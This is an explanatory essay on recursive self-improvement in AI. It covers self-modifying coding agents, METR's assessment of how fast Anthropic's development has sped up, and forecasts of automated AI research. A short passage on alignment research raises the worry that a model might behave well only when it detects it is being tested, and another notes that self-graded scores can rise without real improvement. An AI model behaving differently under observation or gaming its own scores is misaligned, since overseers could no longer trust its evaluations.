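| Chip technology | Changing the factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | 75% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories, several years | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

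These numbers are very rough, and the probabilities leave out regulation, war and other efforts to slow the process. Chip technology gets better odds than software because it has a better track record. Each time the industry doubled its total research on hardware, the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled about five times. Part of that came from better equipment and more experiments, so the returns to research labour alone would be lower.

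Chip production is a simpler case. If robots can build everything that a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Output then grows at least as fast as the number of robots, and faster if the robots improve. A shortage of raw materials could prevent this, but people have generally found ways around such shortages.

A slower loop is therefore more likely to accelerate eventually but less likely to do so suddenly. The time between model generations explains both the delay and the limits on speed. By one estimate, the theoretical maximum is about one doubling of effective computing power a day, roughly a hundred times the recent pace. If training a new model still took a month, each model would have to bring a billionfold gain over the last to keep up daily doublings. To come near that rate, a company would have to find large improvements that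 don't require training a new model, or cut the training time to hours.

Money links the loops even without robots. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within AI companies. The software loop is hard to sustain when computing power is fixed, and revenue lets computing power grow. They expect this feedback to work more slowly, though, because somebody still has to build the chips.

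Forethought's paper describes a gradual scenario in which better software and chip designs aren't enough to accelerate progress. Growth starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace while companies build factories, and becomes extremely fast only later, as robots take over more of the work. In a bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and progress doesn't accelerate again until chips improve. During the slowdown, someone watching only the software might conclude that the intelligence explosion was over.

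## What have self-improving programs achieved so far?

Researchers have built several programs that rewrite their own code or the software used to train AI, so we can check in small experiments whether each improvement helps find the next.

An AI system can improve what it produces, the tools it works with, or its ability to make further improvements. A system that finds a faster piece of code has improved its product, and one that rewrites the software around a fixed language model has improved its tools. If a system's ability to improve were also growing, later rounds of changes would achieve more than earlier ones for the same effort.

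### Changing only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel Machine, which would run two programs side by side, one working on the machine's task and the other searching for proofs. The designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, what they know about the environment, and a formula that scores the machine's success. When the search proves that a particular rewrite of the code would give a higher expected score than leaving it alone, the machine makes the change. It can replace any part of its code this way, including the proof search.

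A Gödel Machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. It must account for the effects on all later rewrites too. A Gödel Machine would therefore improve its ability to improve, and it would never make a change that its axioms showed to be harmful.

The need for a proof also makes the design impractical. Schmidhuber's search tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer ones less time. If these programs are written in a language with ten instructions, and the shortest useful one has 30 instructions and takes a thousand steps, the search would need roughly $10^{33}$ steps, or about 30 million years on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. The method is optimal only if you ignore constant factors, such as the $10^{30}$ in this example. Schmidhuber hoped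 that the machine would find ways to speed up its own search, and he left open which theorems people should give it at the start to make it practical.

Some changes may also be useful without being provably so, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't prove such changes useful either. But people often adopt changes without proof, because they can test them.

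### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They point out that nobody can prove, for example, that a new testing tool will help an AI programmer, because a tool that suits one language model may confuse another. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. Only this code changes, while the language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same.

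In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Another model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement. The agent then writes this improvement into its own code, and the new version takes a programming test. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

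After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14 to 38 per cent. The system made changes that a human engineer might have made, such as letting agents view part of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

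The Polyglot score probably overstates the gain. It comes from the 50 tasks that the system used to choose between agents, and some agents may have done well on them by luck. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both those tasks and the full benchmark, and the best agent scored 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system, which help to show where the gains came from.

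| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the best version so far | 40% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

When the original agent made every change, the agent doing the rewriting never improved, but its changes still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points. Letting the improved agents rewrite themselves added another 11 points, and 10 on Polyglot. With self-rewriting, 51 per cent of new versions could still edit code, against 33 per cent without it.

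This is evidence that the system became better at improving itself, but the effect was modest. The full run also cost about 22,000 dollars, compared with about 10,000 for each weaker version whose cost the researchers reported, so some of its lead may come from the extra spending. Each point it gained on SWE-bench cost about 730 dollars, against about 530 for the version in which the original agent made every change.

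The variant that kept only its latest version came closest to the popular picture of a machine that repeatedly rewrites itself. It gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because after one bad change, the weakened agent had to make all the later changes. Keeping old versions to go back to mattered more than having the agent modify itself.

The best SWE-bench agent's tools also helped other models. They raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, from 19 to 59.5 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23 to 33 per cent. The tools from the Polyglot run added only about one point when the researchers swapped in either Claude model.

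Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept improving, so their experiment doesn't test Ord's expectation that such a loop soon runs out of improvements if the model inside stays the same. Developers who could also change the model achieved much higher scores. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, notes that several leading systems had passed 85 per cent on this version of SWE-bench by early 2026.

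### Successors that change the test or the model

An agent with a poor score may still produce good successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine accounts for this only by keeping weaker agents in its archive. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that a successor called the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do. Another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the tests evolve along with the agents, which removes one of the fixed parts. Changing the tests also makes progress harder to measure, because a rising score means little if the test is changing too.

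*SIA* (2026) describes a system that can change the model as well as the code around it. One task was to write a graphics chip program for a calculation used in predicting protein shapes. Changing only the surrounding code made the program 1.14 times as fast as the starting version. When the system also trained the model on its results, the program became 14 times as fast as the starting version. The training taught the model how to use that particular chip, which changes to the surrounding code had not done.

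This suggests that self-improvement can go much further when the model can change. But the result comes from one task with an exact score, and a model that has learned to write fast code for one chip isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

Most self-improvement loops seem to level off quickly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, but this stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often make their answers worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang distinguish getting better at a task within a fixed method from getting better at improving, and conclude that no system in actual use has convincingly done the latter.

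A self-improvement loop that depends on outside feedback can go only as far as its test allows. If a model grades its own answers, its grades can rise even when the answers don't improve.

### Faster parts for building AI

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the faster way to multiply matrices, has also worked on Google's own software. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user usually provides the evaluator, which scores each attempt. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of code for training its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so it slightly sped up training for the family of models it relies on.

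On a three-month training run, 1 per cent is about 22 hours. If speeding up the code by 23 per cent saved only 1 per cent of the training time, that code took up about 5 per cent of it, so the total saving would be only about 5 per cent even if the code took no time to run. To shorten a generation much, AlphaEvolve would have to find many other slow parts, and the saving from each would be limited in a similar way.

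Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve also discovered a better way of scheduling tasks, which continuously recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres. All these figures come from Google, and none of them shows that a later round of improvement achieved more because of an earlier one.

The effect on engineers' time may be larger. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimising such code from weeks to days. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta that reduced it from weeks to hours. Its programs ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, a general-purpose AI toolkit, but were only competitive with code handwritten by experts. The large speedups therefore mainly reflect how inefficient the PyTorch versions were. Meta uses the system largely for models that recommend content and advertisements, and faster recommendations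 don't make the system better at writing code.

People still have to set the goals for these systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve in mathematics. The experts had to describe the problem and supply a first program, then spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer the system to valid solutions.

Another limit, according to *ForgeTrain* (2026), is that AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve improve self-contained parts, which a computer can test in isolation for speed and correctness. A complete training framework is harder to build this way because it is correct only if a whole training run goes well, so an error may not show up until the run is far along. *ForgeTrain* attempts to build complete frameworks.

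### Research that a computer can score

*When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic gives each new version of Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

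A training run that took an hour with the starting code would take 20 minutes after Opus 4's changes and just over a minute after Mythos Preview's. But Anthropic's real training code could be sped up this much only if it were as wasteful as the starting code, and engineers have presumably been optimising it for years. The test is better evidence that Claude has become good at this kind of work than that AI development has sped up by a similar factor.

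We also don't know whether the rise from 3 to 52 is an example of compounding. Each version of Claude did better than the one a year before, but Anthropic's staff built those versions with Claude's help, and the test can't separate their work from Claude's. Anthropic also chose the goal and the checks in advance, and it reports the results itself.

In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest possible result was the weak model's own performance, and the highest was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between these in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, using about 18,000 dollars of computing. The agents proposed ideas, ran every experiment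 and shared their findings with one another.

The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent does more per hour. But a company can buy a great deal of competent research for 18,000 dollars if the results can be scored. Anthropic says that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those it releases. The agents may have found methods that suited the small models in the experiment. Their discoveries also didn't go into building better agents, so the project, though productive, was not a self-improvement loop.

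### Research that people have to judge

Lermen argues that automation will help research on capabilities much more than research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Benchmarks in coding and mathematics give a clear score, but properties such as honesty are hard to define, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. The agents in Anthropic's experiment did do alignment research, but the researchers had first turned an alignment question into a number to maximise, which isn't possible for many alignment questions.

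Choosing what to work on has no ready-made score either. Anthropic says Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals. For now, people are also better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

A machine that designed its successors would constantly have to decide what to do next, so it matters whether AI is getting better at this. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of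 November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for the best model of April 2026.

The improvement is probably real, since each model faced the same moments. But 51 per cent doesn't mean the models had caught up with the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. A model could win most of these comparisons and still make worse choices than the researchers at typical moments.

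## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's staff use each version of Claude to help build the next, which creates, across the whole company, the kind of feedback loop that the small experiments imitate. Outsiders usually see only the resulting models, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR study the process from the inside. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November.

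METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR thought most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

### What METR measured

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, staff numbers and its spending on AI agents. METR worked from these records and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

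The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year, not that its models are 1.9 times as capable.

Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. They raised the estimated speed-up, which Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

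The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but researchers building such an index also have to estimate how hard the test questions are. When a new model solves 50 problems that the previous one couldn't, the gain is small if they were only slightly harder than the problems the old model could solve, and large if they were much harder. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimates ran from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

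The tests are also becoming too easy to separate the best models well, and METR lists other reasons why the index could mislead in either direction. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and AI may be improving fastest at these, so it could exaggerate the speed-up. But METR also found that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. If the index rose by 10 points a year in that period but 13 would have been normal, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

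### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up. Tripling computing power every year can explain steady progress, but progress should speed up only if computing power starts to grow faster than that. Extra computing power for experiments could still have contributed, because METR's statement covers only training.

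The result surprised some of the people who produced it. Before the assessment, METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising because each improvement is harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to make up for this, and AI labour is an obvious candidate.

AI could have helped by making experiments quicker to code. Brinsa reports that one researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more of them. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since then.

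METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. On that estimate, if progress was twice as fast as before, the other causes alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagree on how much AI contributed. METR calls its estimate subjective, and no experiment supports it directly. To test it, Anthropic would have to make some of its researchers work without AI for months and compare their progress with everyone else's.

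### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a smaller experiment of this kind, a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

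That trial tested tools from early 2025, and AI tools have improved greatly since. *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that METR started a new study but couldn't get reliable results, partly because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. The earlier trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up.

In informal polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People voted with little thought, and making each person more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week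 for the results.

The figures for code are better measured. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about eight times as much code a day into the company's shared software as they did in 2021 to 2024.

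Knowing that AI wrote the code isn't enough to work out how much time it saved. When a manager dictates a letter, the secretary writes all of it, but the manager may still spend almost as long deciding what to say as they would have spent writing it.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase nevertheless implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. An example shows how the argument works. Suppose research needs code and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that output is proportional to

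$$\text{code}^{\,a} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-a}.$$

If code and other work matter equally, $a$ is one half. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times the output. Output doubles if $a$ is a third and rises only about 1.7-fold if $a$ is a quarter. If Claude needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles when $a$ is one half.

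Kwa points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, with every experiment requiring a fixed amount of it, the amount of code would be limited too. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and coding became instant, they could run twice as many experiments and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck, provided that the extra code is useful.

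AI might not be speeding up its own development. A reader replied that teams may use easily produced code to test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Much of a company's code also has nothing to do with research. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

The figures also have different starting points, so we can't rank them as estimates of the same thing.

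| Measure | Increase | Compared with | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day | 8 times | 2021 to 2024 | Quality of the code, and all other work |
| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity | 12 times | Working without AI | Errors of judgment, and waiting for other people or computers |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 | Progress at tasks that are hard to check |

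Researchers were already using AI during METR's baseline period, so the baseline pace includes some of AI's contribution. The 1.9 figure is therefore not an estimate of how much slower Anthropic would be without any AI.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's part in research more directly. In September 2026 it published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and engineering that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so if Claude misjudges its own role, that could affect the result.

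Claude's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads the routine tasks and everyone is waiting for the difficult ones.

OpenAI made a similar claim that month, when it said it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. These tasks are much longer than those AI could do a few years ago, but completing them doesn't necessarily make the laboratory faster, because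 defining the tasks and checking the results takes time from the people whose judgment is scarcest.

### The case that the trend hadn't changed

In a September 2026 essay asking where the intelligence explosion was, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the main trends looked steady and that OpenAI's models had shown no clear rise on real research tasks. This was a reasonable reading of the public evidence. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend for Anthropic, but they don't show that the rest of the industry has sped up as much.

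In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, which offer another way to check whether AI has sped up progress. But these records don't directly measure the speed of AI research. AI could prove many more theorems without making AI research faster, and a company could speed up its research for months before outsiders used the resulting models to discover anything.

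Anthropic's published estimates were also lower at first. Its August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and METR's 1.9 continue this rise, which is partly due to newer models.

But newer models don't explain the whole difference. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that its overall speed-up plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating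 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds to determine when AI research calls for more caution. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

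In May, METR had already reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research showing how badly people answer such questions. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

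This criticism also applies to evidence for a speed-up. If a staff survey can't show that the risk is low, a Slack poll can't show that research is 12 times as fast either. The November assessment is more convincing because it relies mainly on benchmark scores and internal records, which agree with the staff's impressions.

Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These expectations make it less likely that the evaluators found a doubling because they were looking for one.

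### What Anthropic kept back

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that something was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists what the public can't see, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

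Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

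His argument is plausible. If a particular way of using AI agents had doubled the pace of research, competitors would want to know, and the risks might grow if they all copied it. But the same redactions would hide evidence that the speed-up was smaller than METR thinks, or much larger. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the hidden evidence.

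There are some reasons to trust METR's review. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that it might lose access if it criticised the redactions. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, and did so before METR had reached a conclusion.

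### A one-off jump or a loop that feeds itself?

If an index that used to rise by 10 points a year rises by 20, the company could have had a single lucky year, moved to a faster but steady pace, or entered a loop in which the pace keeps rising. All three can produce the same total over a year.

| Pattern | First half of the year | Second half | Whole year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
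| Faster but steady pace | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Pace that keeps rising | 8 | 12 | 20 | 36 |

The newest models are the best evidence against a one-off jump, because after a jump the gains should fall back to their old size. Brinsa reports that when METR added the newest unreleased models, a lasting change in the trend looked more plausible than a single jump. Telling a steady pace from a rising one is much harder. In the table, the gains under these two paces differ by only two points in the second half of the year, though the difference would be 16 points by the end of the following year. METR's estimate of the pace is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one.

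METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and says it may be giving them too little weight. It saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident about this either. It concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, which is a weaker claim than saying that acceleration is already under way.

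If METR is right about the 80 per cent, recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense is already under way at Anthropic. But the loop may still be too weak to keep accelerating on its own, since Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is 0.6 and the threshold is 1. Their estimate depends partly on the gains that engineers report, so it has the same weakness as the polls.

For now, people are still involved in every cycle of AI development. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life". If AI starts making such contributions, the pace could change again, and measurements from when it was only assisting people would be a poor guide to what happens next.

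A faster pace in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic might also hire more people and buy more chips. The evidence would be much stronger if progress kept accelerating while its research staff and computing power grew no faster than before.

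## How well has anyone forecast the step to better intelligence?

People have been predicting dates for the step to better intelligence for more than sixty years, and some of those dates have passed. It is too early to judge forecasts of the explosion itself, but forecasters have also predicted the stages that lead up to it, and several of those predictions can now be checked.

### Sixty years of dates

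Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978 and later the end of the twentieth century, both passed without one. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, were also early. In 1958 they expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

In 1993, Vinge acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if intelligence greater than ours arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the period he forecast runs until the end of 2030.

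The window is 25 years wide, though, and Vinge defined the event broadly. He counted four ways to reach it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", people who work so closely with computers that they become superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. Even in 1993 he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a loose reading, a scientist with today's AI tools might already count as superhuman, and Vinge's forecast would have come true without Good's machine.

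Vinge also expected the breakthrough to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who made it. He imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. So far, companies have instead announced years in advance that they want to automate AI research, and outside evaluators visit to measure their progress.

Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Twenty years later, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and used this to reach a median date of 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Her forecast used far more evidence than the earlier ones, but many people in AI now expect dates closer to Kurzweil's.

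Kurzweil and Legg shouldn't get too much credit for this, because if a dozen people each pick a different decade between 1980 and 2100, one of them will probably be right even if they all guess at random. Kurzweil does deserve some credit for sticking to 2029 as the year a machine passes his version of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes picked the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time. But Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the subject with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews.

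### Which event does each forecast date?

In *Automating AI Research*, an essay from May 2026, Jack Clark gives odds of about 60 per cent that a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no people involved by the end of 2028, and 30 per cent for 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he bases the forecast mainly on public results. For example, the best score on a test of reproducing published research from its code rose from about 21 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On a harder test, in which AI has to improve small language models, it scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, against 51 per cent for versions that human experts had trained.

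Clark says what would change his mind, which few forecasters do. If nobody has automated AI research by the end of 2028, he will conclude that today's approach has some basic flaw that people will have to fix.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target, and a company may choose a target to motivate its staff or impress investors. In September 2026, the month it had aimed for, OpenAI did announce that it had reached its previous goal, an automated research intern, but it had defined that goal and measured the result itself.

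The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, came with forecasts of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that would let a company run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. Each agent must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the agents to choose what to work on. Three sets of forecasts had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, and according to a disclaimer from December 2025, they rely substantially on intuitive judgment.

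In the scenario, AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and ends the year far beyond human ability. OpenAI's intern, which does well-defined tasks while people set the priorities, roughly matches the scenario's start of 2027, so the early part has held up well. The leap past human ability, which made the scenario famous, is still in the future, and a forecaster who expected a long plateau after the intern could have made the same early predictions.

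Other forecasts concern human-level AI in general. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence is less demanding, requiring only that AI outperform people at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive openly talked about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

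Suppose that in 2028 a company's AI writes all the code and runs every experiment, while ten people still decide which experiments are worth running. The forecast event would have happened by some forecasters' definitions but not by others'.

| Event | Forecast | Has it happened at this company? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | Medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 | Yes, if the AI is fast and cheap enough |
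| A leading model trains its successor without people (Clark) | 60% by the end of 2028 | No |
| AI beats people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Arriving, according to some industry leaders in 2026 | Unclear, because AI research is a small part of the economy |
| AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050, if before 2100 | Unclear, because the AI might be a poor lawyer |

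Two people could expect exactly this company in 2028 and still publish dates twenty years apart because they use different definitions. People who use the same definition also disagree, but we can learn very little from a date without knowing the definition behind it.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But 16 raised technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

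Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. This difference comes partly from what each group sees at work. One researcher who had left a leading company said that people inside remember that the objections of two and four years ago turned out to be false. The companies' leaders also encourage discussion of automated AI research, while a PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

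Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the companies benefit when investors believe in it too. Academics win respect by criticising, and they have watched promises about AI go unmet for decades. The company researchers probably know more about the next year, because they use unreleased models. That advantage shrinks for questions about what happens once AI does all the research, because nobody has seen that happen.

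One company researcher expected AI to manage tasks that take a person 40 hours after task length had doubled about five more times, at roughly one doubling every four months, which would mean the spring of 2027. Clark puts the best model of early 2026 at about 12 hours, less than two doublings short of 40. The forecast looks too cautious, even though it came from the supposedly optimistic camp.

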